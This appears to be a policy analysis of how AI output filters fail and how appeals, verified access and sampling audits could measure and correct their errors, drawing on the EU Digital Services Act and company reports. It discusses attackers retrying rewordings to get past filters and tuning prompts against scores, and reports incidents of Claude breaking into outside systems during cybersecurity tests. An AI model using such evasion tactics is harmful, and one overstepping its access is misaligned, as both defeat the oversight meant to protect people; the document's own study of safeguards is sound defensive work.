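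Attackers adapt to both kinds of filter, but they can adapt faster against a language model. A spammer may lose an account with each failed attempt, while a chatbot user can try another wording within seconds. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a filter with 95% recall would have a 64% chance of missing at least one. Recall on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter stops a determined attacker, and platform recall figures don't help either. But the trade-off in Meta's matching of altered images also applies to language model filters, as the extra wrong blocks after the Amazon bypass showed.

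Conversations with language models are private, so third parties can't find and report misses as users and campaigners do on social media. Random sampling still works in principle, but at the first estimate's rate of 500 misses in a billion exchanges, reviewers would have to read about two million allowed exchanges, on average, to find one. Pinterest's method, which samples risky items more often and then corrects for the oversampling, would be more practical, but it would still have trouble finding misses scored as perfectly safe.

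An output filter can stop an answer before anyone reads it, whereas a platform often removes a post after people have seen it, so a correct block may prevent more of the harm. But a wrong block also does its damage immediately. Meta decides complaints in a median of 0.9 hours, which is fast enough to help with many posts but too slow for most chats. The evidence on sudden failures, such as Meta's bug that briefly doubled its false positives, still applies to output filters. In the first estimate, a similar bug would add 500,000 wrong blocks a day.

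Finally, rephrasing is easy, which makes many wrong blocks less harmful than wrongful removals, but it also helps people whom the filter was right to stop. In Kireyev's data on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty, which made the model try again and often produce the content it had just refused. Of the non-empty messages, 78% repeated or escalated the request. These users were unusually persistent, and a separate filter may be more consistent than a model's own refusals. Still, a company that treats every successful retry as a corrected false positive will count some false negatives as improvements. Many social media users who are wrongly moderated never appeal, and the same is probably true of language model users.

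## Which appeal mechanisms should carry over

Few people will complain when a filter wrongly blocks a chatbot's answer, so an appeal mechanism should be judged partly by how much it helps users who don't appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act is the most developed template, but little of it seems to apply to blocked answers.

### The DSA's three steps

Article 17 of the law's final text, published by the Council of the EU, covers hosting services, which store information provided by users at their request. A hosting service must give the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, cuts off payments, suspends all or part of the service, or closes an account. This applies only if it acted because the user provided something that was illegal or broke its terms. The explanation must be as precise as is reasonable in the circumstances, so it can be somewhat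 vague on dangerous subjects. People who send deceptive commercial content in bulk get no statement.

Article 20 covers only online platforms, which are hosting services that also make users' information public. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform must promptly reverse a decision that the complaint shows to be wrong. The platform can't decide complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The law sets no minimum for how closely a person looks at each complaint, so software may still do most of the reviewing.

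Article 21, which provides for outside appeal bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, also covers only online platforms. These bodies have 90 days to decide a case, or up to 180 if it is highly complex. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins.

### Which parts of Claude and ChatGPT are covered

In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that a chatbot's answers are not hosted content, because the model generates them. They think users' prompts are hosted content, since users expect to find their conversations when they return. But private prompts don't make a chatbot an online platform, because a platform has to make content public. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users configure, do meet that definition when their creators make them public.

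On this reading, a company that bans someone over private prompts owes them a statement of reasons under Article 17, but it is unclear whether Articles 20 and 21 also apply. None of the three articles covers a block aimed at the model's own text. If the prompt triggered the block, the user could argue that the company had suspended part of the service over something the user provided. That argument appears to be untested, and other scholars say a chatbot is not a hosting service.

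The companies' own reports are consistent with the law having a narrow reach. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai. It lists prompt classifiers among protections that also apply to parts of the service outside the law's scope. For the parts within scope, the measures it lists include blocking web addresses in search results and acting against accounts.

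OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Users can contest "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but the letter doesn't specify which ones. In its report for 2024, OpenAI named account terminations, limits on sharing conversations, blocked search results, restrictions on custom GPTs and removals from its forums, but not blocked answers.

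The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that the search function averaged 185.6 million over the six months to September 30. The extra duties that come with the designation start in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many chats involve no web search and that the chat function's legal status is still unsettled.

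The designation does little to help users whose answers are blocked. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* lists the core duties as risk assessments, independent audits, more transparency and data access for researchers. None of these lets a user contest a decision. AI companies would therefore have to adopt most appeal mechanisms for their filters voluntarily, and how useful each mechanism is depends on the kind of error.

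| Mechanism | One blocked answer | Repeated blocks of a legitimate profession | Account ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with a reason category | Always | Always | Always, with more detail |
| Automatic check by a stronger classifier | Yes | Only if it makes different errors | Not enough by itself |
| Human review | A sample of appeals | Yes, of the pattern | Every appeal |
| Verified access | No | Best option | May prevent some bans |
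| Outside settlement | Too slow | Possible through a test case | Yes |
| Correcting similar errors together | Helps the next user | Yes | Yes, especially after a bug |

### Notice, and whether reasons help attackers

Users should be notified when a filter acts, because every other appeal mechanism depends on their knowing that it did. Fable 5's hidden safeguard made that impossible. A notice takes little effort to provide, and Anthropic already shows one when its apps switch models. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* says only that the company "may notify" users of an enforcement action and its reasons.

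Platform cases show that an appeal can fail because the notice doesn't explain the violation. Many people who wrote to the Oversight Board about banned Instagram accounts didn't know what they had supposedly done wrong. A ChatGPT user quoted in *Account Deactivated* had the same problem, and asked how anyone could disprove an accusation they didn't understand. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not give any more information about the decision.

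A detailed explanation of a block can help attackers, but a broad category such as "biology" adds little to what an attacker learns from the block itself, since someone asking about a pathogen already knows the subject. A numerical score would be much more dangerous because an attacker could keep every rewording that lowered it until the score reached the threshold.

It is harder to decide whether the notice should show where the trigger was. The location would help a user whose stored memory contains an innocent sentence that keeps setting off the filter, but it would also help an attacker who is testing where to hide instructions. The benefit probably outweighs the risk for most subjects, and a company could leave out the location when the subject is weapons. A ban justifies more detail, at least the rule and the date of the conversation, because the user loses much more.

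### An automatic second check

A stronger classifier can recheck a block within seconds, while the answer is still useful. The platform evidence mostly shows how such rechecks can fail. In the Al-Shifa case, the automated appeal repeated the first mistake. A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, which is more likely if it uses another kind of classifier or has more context, such as the user's explanation.

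It also matters whether the check runs on every block or only when a user asks. In the earlier estimate for a service with a billion exchanges a day, the filter made 500,000 wrong blocks and 9,500 right ones. Suppose a stronger classifier would clear 90% of the wrong blocks and mistakenly clear 5% of the right ones. If it checked every block, it would release 450,000 harmless exchanges and 475 harmful ones, or about 950 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

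Suppose the check runs only when a user asks for it, and that 3.5% of wrongly blocked users ask, along with everyone whose harmful request was blocked. It would release 15,750 harmless exchanges and the same 475 harmful ones, a ratio of only 33 to 1. A "check again" button is therefore worse than an automatic check, because attackers have more reason to press it than ordinary users do.

The 90% is optimistic because the estimate's false positive rate comes from a filter that already has two stages, so this would be a third check on the cases that the first two got wrong. It should take little computing power, since only about one exchange in 2,000 would need it. Persistent attackers could still look for a wording that passes all the checks, so the company should also limit repeated attempts.

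### Human review and its staffing

People appeal account bans at a fairly steady rate. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans and 36,000 appeals for the second half of 2024, a rate of 3.3%, close to the 3.5% for the first half of 2026. If users appealed 3.5% of 500,000 daily wrong blocks and each appeal took five minutes, then

500,000 × 0.035 × 5 minutes = 87,500 minutes ≈ 1,460 hours a day.

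That is about 180 eight-hour shifts every day of the year, or roughly 255 full-time reviewers before holidays and sick leave. At an assumed $40 an hour, the work would cost $21 million a year. A large AI company could afford that, but the number of appeals is very uncertain. Rewording a question is easier than appealing, so the appeal rate could be well below 3.5%. But if appealing took one click and the rate rose to 20%, about the rate for Facebook's removals of hateful conduct in the EU, the work would grow to about 8,300 hours a day.

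Each review would cost $3.33, more than the earlier estimates of what an ordinary exchange is worth to its user ($0.10 to $1.11). The user would probably have moved on by the time a reviewer answered. Human review of blocked answers is therefore poor value, except where a single block makes a professional lose hours of work.

Almost all of these appeals would deserve to succeed, because only 1.9% of the filter's blocks are correct. But if the filter granted every appeal and everyone with a harmful request learned to appeal, it would not stop any harmful requests. Of the 27,000 appeals, 9,500 (35%) would then be harmful.

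Reviewing a random sample is a better use of staff. Reviewing 500 appeals a day would take about 42 hours of staff time. If a single fault in the filter caused 1% of all appeals, a day's sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those appeals. Reviewers would need several similar cases to recognize the fault, and would probably see enough within a day or two.

Bans are different because there are fewer of them and each does more damage. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. Spending 15 minutes on each would take about 550 hours a day. Anthropic has a form for banned users, a review button for organizations it has paused and an email address for disputed warnings. It warns that replies are slower than usual after a recent launch. Backlogs, automation and reviewers who simply repeat the original reasoning can each make human review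 ineffective.

Human review also exposes private conversations, which may include a patient's symptoms or an employer's code. OpenAI already lets staff review flagged content whether or not anyone appeals, which weakens this objection. An appeal can protect privacy better than that existing review if the user agrees to it and the reviewer sees only the flagged exchange. But the user can't consent for other people mentioned in the conversation, so a therapist who appeals should be able to remove names first.

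### Verified access for people who are blocked repeatedly

Appeals are a poor remedy for users whose ordinary work keeps triggering the filter. The virologist in the earlier example sent 100 messages a month and had about five wrongly flagged, or about 60 a year. At an appeal rate of 3.5%, the company would receive about two appeals a year from the virologist. If the virologist appealed every error, reviewers would spend five hours a year on one person, and the filter would still block later questions.

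Verifying the virologist's identity and purpose once could prevent most of these blocks. Even if that took an hour of staff time, it would take less time than handling three months of appeals. OpenAI's Trusted Access and Anthropic's verification programs already take a similar approach. Platform records offer little direct evidence for it because platforms mostly judge posts by their content. The main argument for it is that model filters' errors are heavily concentrated in a few fields.

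Verified access fails if someone steals or rents an approved account, or if an approved person has bad intentions, so companies still need some monitoring of these accounts. It can also exclude students, independent researchers and people at small institutions, who may find it hard to prove a legitimate purpose and whose blocked questions will look the same as before. If an approval is narrow, a scientist may have to apply again for every new project.

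### Correcting similar errors together

One successful appeal should prompt a search for other users with the same problem. Without that search, the same error can keep affecting other people, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon. Meta's "appeals circuit breaker" is a good model because its automatic pause also helps people who never appealed.

OpenAI has corrected account errors as a group. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notice, records that the company restored "incorrectly suspended users" on June 5, less than three hours after it began investigating. But group correction can leave out people whose appeals are already closed. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron complained of losing an immediate appeal during a mass suspension, while users who had waited got their accounts back.

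An OpenAI employee disputed this, saying that the company had banned the account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialized team had reviewed it manually. (The employee dated the event to July 5, possibly a slip for June 5.) But the employee confirmed that support can't reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. That rule is hard to defend when the company later finds a bug, since the people who appealed before the discovery could be the only ones left without a remedy. A company that corrects a group of errors should also reopen the rejected appeals from that group.

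Grouping similar cases is harder for a model filter than for a matching bank. Copies of an image share a fingerprint, but two conversations about vaccine research may have few words in common, and a loose definition of similarity could release dangerous exchanges along with harmless ones. Attackers could also submit many innocent appeals on topics close to their target, hoping to get the filter paused there. An automatic pause is probably worth that risk for mild categories such as rudeness, but for weapons, a cluster of successful appeals should alert a person instead.

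### Outside settlement

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision. A decision that slow is useless for a blocked answer, because the user needed the answer the same day and the company may have retrained the filter by then. But bans last, so it can still restore a banned user's account and the conversations stored in it.

Appeals can help users before any ruling. Eder and colleagues report that in 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, platforms corrected their own decisions early in the proceedings, after receiving the user's explanation. The share was above half at one platform and around 2% at another. Counting these early corrections, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases involving TikTok and fewer than 7% of those involving Meta. A company that doesn't want to cooperate can therefore make the process nearly useless.

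It can also withhold the evidence, as platforms do in most disputes over suspended accounts. The privacy concern that YouTube raised about the Appeals Centre is more serious for chatbot conversations, which can be long, intimate and full of other people's details.

Deletion is another obstacle because Anthropic's 30-day retention period is less than half as long as the average dispute. An appeal would therefore have to stop the disputed exchange from being deleted. The company could also give the user a digitally signed copy of the flagged exchange. An outside body could then check that the text was genuine without waiting for the company, and the user would decide whether to share it.

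When a filter repeatedly blocks people in the same profession, an organization that represents them could bring a test case to an outside body. The DSA lets users authorize an organization to complain for them, and according to its preamble, some organizations are particularly good at detecting wrong moderation decisions. If the law covered these blocks, or a company accepted such cases voluntarily, a society of microbiologists could submit a dozen typical ones. The ruling would take months, but a filter that blocks the same people every week would probably still be blocking them by then.

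### Whether individual appeals can repair a system

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that companies make the most important moderation choices, such as what to automate and how many mistakes to tolerate, before anyone reviews a particular post. In Douek's view, people are wrong to picture moderation as a court deciding one post at a time. Reversing one decision leaves the earlier choices in place, and the people who appeal are not a representative sample of those affected. Douek wants regulators to focus on how companies design and run the whole system.

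The launch of Fable 5, with its deliberately broad biology filter, supports this argument. If a reviewer had restored one student's answer about natural selection, the filter would still have blocked the next student's, so only a change to the classifier could help them all.

Eder and colleagues reply that a company can learn from well-reasoned decisions which rules it applies inconsistently and where its thresholds need adjusting. They mainly describe what platforms could do, and give little evidence of how often platforms do it. In the cartoon case, hundreds of successful appeals didn't lead Meta to fix the bank, but a single inquiry by the Oversight Board did.

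Appeals also give individuals a remedy that better system design can't. Someone who has wrongly lost an account needs it back now, and a lower error rate next year won't restore it. That alone justifies paying for human review of bans, even if the company learns nothing from it. Douek's argument is more convincing for blocked answers, because the individual remedy usually comes too late and rewording the request often works anyway. Those appeals are mainly useful as evidence of where the filter goes wrong, but only if someone at the company is responsible for looking for patterns and has the authority to change the classifier.

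## Which audit mechanisms should carry over

Appeals uncover only the errors that someone notices and reports, so they reveal few of a model filter's wrong blocks and almost none of its misses. To find both, an audit has to check a sample of all the filter's decisions. After the Brazilian breast cancer case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to audit its automated removals this way, but Meta didn't adopt the idea.

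### How a sampling audit works

Auditors first need a complete list of the traffic the filter should check. If they sample only from the filter's logs, they will miss any traffic that never reached it. For example, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months, so they checked none of the 133 million exchanges with contractors in that period.

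The auditors then draw separate random samples of blocked and allowed exchanges, because a single sample of all traffic would contain few blocks. In the earlier estimate for a service with a billion exchanges a day, the filter blocks 509,500, or about one in 2,000. The auditors should draw the samples themselves, since a company that picks the exchanges could leave out the embarrassing ones.

Reviewers label each exchange as harmful or harmless under the company's written rules, without seeing what the filter decided. With a chatbot, the exchange itself can reveal the decision, because a blocked exchange often has no answer or only part of one. To hide it, the auditors could cut off some allowed exchanges at similar points, or have the model finish the blocked answers on a closed system.

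At least two people should label each exchange independently. Their raw agreement can look excellent simply because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 20 of 1,000 exchanges as harmful, but only ten of their choices are the same. They agree on 98% of the exchanges, nearly all of which are harmless. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance alone would produce:

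κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Chance agreement here is 96.1%, so kappa is only 0.49. A kappa that low may mean the written rules are too vague to support a precise error rate. A third reviewer, preferably a specialist, has to settle the disagreements.

Precision is the harmful share of the blocked sample. With the earlier estimate's numbers, a sample of 10,000 blocked exchanges would include about 186 harmful ones, which puts precision between roughly 1.6% and 2.1%. Multiplying the harmless share by the total number of blocks estimates how many blocks were wrong, including those nobody contested. At a minute per label, each reviewer would need about 167 hours, so a small company could afford this half of the audit.

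Recall is much harder to estimate, because the misses are somewhere among 999.5 million allowed exchanges.

### Finding rare misses

If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a simple random sample of all traffic needs about 10 million exchanges to find 100 harmful ones. Labeling each exchange once, at one minute per label, would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work. The filter would have caught about 95 of the 100, so the sample would contain about five misses, and true recall could still be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

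Auditors can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from the allowed exchanges with high classifier scores. An exchange that scored just below the threshold is much more likely to be harmful than one that scored near zero. The table shows an invented breakdown of one day's allowed exchanges, from which the auditors sample one million.

| Classifier score | Allowed exchanges | Misses among them | Exchanges sampled | Misses in the sample, on average | Weight of each miss |
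|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1 million | 300 | 100,000 | 30 | 10 |
| Middling | 50 million | 150 | 500,000 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Low | 948.5 million | 50 | 400,000 | 0.02 | about 2,400 |

This sample would contain about 31 misses, compared with an average of half a miss in a simple random sample of the same size. To correct for the uneven sampling, the auditors do as Pinterest does and weight each miss by the inverse of *π*, the chance that they would select that exchange:

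estimated misses = sum of 1/*π* over all the misses found.

The low-scoring group remains a problem. The auditors would usually find no misses there and estimate a total of about 450 instead of 500. They couldn't know that this error was small, because when a sample of *n* exchanges contains no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 400,000 exchanges, this allows up to 7,100 misses in the low-scoring group, which would make recall 56% instead of 95%. An exchange disguised well enough to fool the classifier completely would fall in this group.

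Auditors can look for such misses with a signal other than the filter's own score, such as an unrelated classifier's score or a burst of reworded requests after a block. They can also send known attacks through the live system and count how many it catches, though this measures recall only on known attacks.

Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the recall estimate. If they mislabeled 1 in 10,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, the weighted estimate would include about 100,000 false misses, and recall would appear to be under 9%. But the sample would contain only about 100 of these mistakes, so specialists could recheck every apparent miss.

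A search for incidents can easily overlook part of the data, as Anthropic's did when it looked for cases of its models breaking into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set, which contained a fourth incident, only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

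The company then screened 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found nothing else as serious. That result depends on how reliably the screen detected internet access, which the company could test by reviewing a random sample of the other 472 million.

### Published error indicators and the decisions database

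Articles 15 and 42 of the DSA require the largest platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy for each official EU language. AI companies should also report accuracy by language, because an average can hide differences as large as those in Meta's overturn rates.

An AI company should base its figures on a random sample of live traffic instead of choosing which items to evaluate. The social media platforms were free to choose, which made their figures for late 2025 so inconsistent. A weapons filter would have too few known misses to estimate recall separately for each language, but the company could translate one set of test attacks and report how many the filter caught in each language.

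The EU's public database of statements of reasons records platforms' moderation actions but not the posts themselves, so nobody can use it to check whether a removal was right. It also has no entries for posts that platforms wrongly left up. It does show how platforms moderate. Papaevangelou and Votta analyzed 439 million statements that eight large platforms filed over four months from September 2023. The platforms had applied 99% of their decisions uniformly across the European Economic Area. Automated decisions tended to be faster than manual ones and less often limited to particular countries. Platforms don't have to report the language of a post, so researchers can't use the database to tell whether moderation is worse in small languages.

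The database is most useful when combined with other records. Papaevangelou and Votta cite earlier research which found that X claimed in its statements to moderate entirely by hand, but described automated tools in its transparency reports.

A similar database for the filter in the earlier estimate would gain about 94 million entries in half a year, far fewer than the 630 million that eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025. Without the conversations, each entry would contain little more than a date, a category and an action, yet an entry about an unusual subject in a rare language might still identify someone. Daily counts by category would be safer and nearly as useful. If blocks were independent, the daily total of 509,500 would vary by chance by less than 0.3% on most days. An unannounced threshold change would stand out, unless users' questions changed at the same time.

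### Yearly independent audits

Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 of these audits. Temu and XNXX had not published theirs by December 2025.

Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of their opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. The worst result in content moderation was for the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how they can contest it, on which 43% of the audit reports were negative. KPMG links the increase in negative opinions on complaints and enforcement to delays, weak dispute handling and inadequate controls.

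The overall opinions are hard to compare. X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many open investigations. In the same situation, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Wikipedia went from being the only service without a negative opinion to having the highest share of them. Part of that change may come from how KPMG counted, since Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law and KPMG applied it to every obligation in the article. The reports also disclosed their testing methods inconsistently. KPMG is an audit firm, so it has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of such audits.

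These audits test whether a platform meets its legal duties, which it can do with a mediocre classifier. Snapchat received no negative opinions in its audit, but its accuracy figures for the second half of 2025 contradict each other. An auditor of an output filter should therefore draw and label a new sample, because confirming that the company has a sampling procedure would show very little about the filter's errors.

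A yearly audit is also slow for a product that changes so often. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters several times in less than three months, so an audit of the current version could be out of date before it is published. The company could instead sample its traffic continuously, and the auditor could recheck exchanges from across the year.

### Access for researchers

Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. KPMG found no negative audit opinions on this article, but the auditors had done only limited testing and some investigations were still open. The lack of negative opinions is therefore weak evidence that researcher access works.

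For model filters, outside researchers could be especially good at finding misses in the low-scoring group, because they would bring search methods that the company hadn't used to build the filter. But they would have to read private conversations. They could read them on the company's premises, with names removed and no way to copy the text. Asking users to donate their conversations would be less intrusive, but people who obtained help with a weapon are unlikely to volunteer.

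### Outside checks on AI companies

Government researchers already test some filters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the versions of Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the update that blocked the Amazon technique. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of a judgment about misuse, and it includes neither an error rate nor an assessment of the new classifier's extra wrong blocks. The government had just restricted a model over a bypass, so it would naturally care more about misses than about wrong blocks.

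Anthropic has promised the government early access to future safeguards as well as models. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating the severity of bypasses. The criteria are how much a technique adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it requires and how easily other people could find it. Auditors could use a similar scale to weight misses, so that an answer found in textbooks would count for much less than one that gives an expert new abilities.

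METR's reviews of Anthropic concern other risks, but they are good evidence of how much outsiders can learn from a company's internal material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Their best guess was that the company was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

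Jurkovic and colleagues saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, including examples withheld from the public. These led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. A company's public account of its output filters could mislead readers in the same way.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. However, the reviewers worked only from the internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

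Readers may not see the evidence even when an auditor is free to publish its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended heavily on redacted material.

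Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If evaluators published only a verdict, a company could choose a friendly evaluator and few people would be able to tell. Cotra, who works at METR, is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which nobody has settled methods for measuring. This recommendation is easier to follow for output filters, because error rates have standard definitions and reveal little about how a company trains its models.

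### Privacy, secrecy and independence

The million exchanges in the example are only 0.1% of a day's traffic, but having strangers read that many private conversations is a serious intrusion. A language model could label them first, as at Pinterest, and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers along with a small random sample of the rest. That would spare most users, but any harmful exchange the model missed would probably go uncounted. An audit also can't cover customers whose traffic the company doesn't keep, so the company should publish their share of total traffic.

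Companies have a good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, since attackers could aim just below them. An error rate for all of biology is much less useful to an attacker. Recall figures for narrow subjects are riskier to publish, because a low figure for one family of toxins would show attackers where to concentrate. The company could give the narrow figures to the auditor and publish only the broad ones, along with the date of every threshold change.

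An auditor who wants a contract renewed has a reason to soften criticism. Still, the many negative opinions in the DSA audits suggest that paid auditors do criticize their clients, at least over procedures. Anthropic lists independence among its criteria for evaluators, who should not own equity in the company they evaluate. Evaluators can also depend on a company for access, and the company might not renew that access after a harsh report. A regulator or an industry fund could reduce both problems by choosing the auditor and guaranteeing access for several years.

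### Figures an AI company could publish

Anthropic already separates its child safety reports by detection method. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for previously unknown material. Its transparency page has no figures on blocked answers. A company could publish the figures below every six months for each subject its filters cover, counting fallbacks as blocks and giving recall as a range.

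| Figure | Count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Exchanges the filter checked | All exchanges it should have checked |
| Flag rate, by language | Exchanges the filter flagged | All exchanges it checked |
| Precision, by language | Sampled blocks that reviewers labeled harmful | All sampled blocks |
| Blocked professional work | Sampled blocks within the filter's scope that appear to have a legitimate purpose | All sampled blocks |
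| False positive rate | Estimated wrong blocks | Estimated harmless exchanges |
| Recall | Estimated right blocks | Estimated right blocks plus estimated misses |
| Repeated blocking | Users with five or more blocks in a month | All users active that month |
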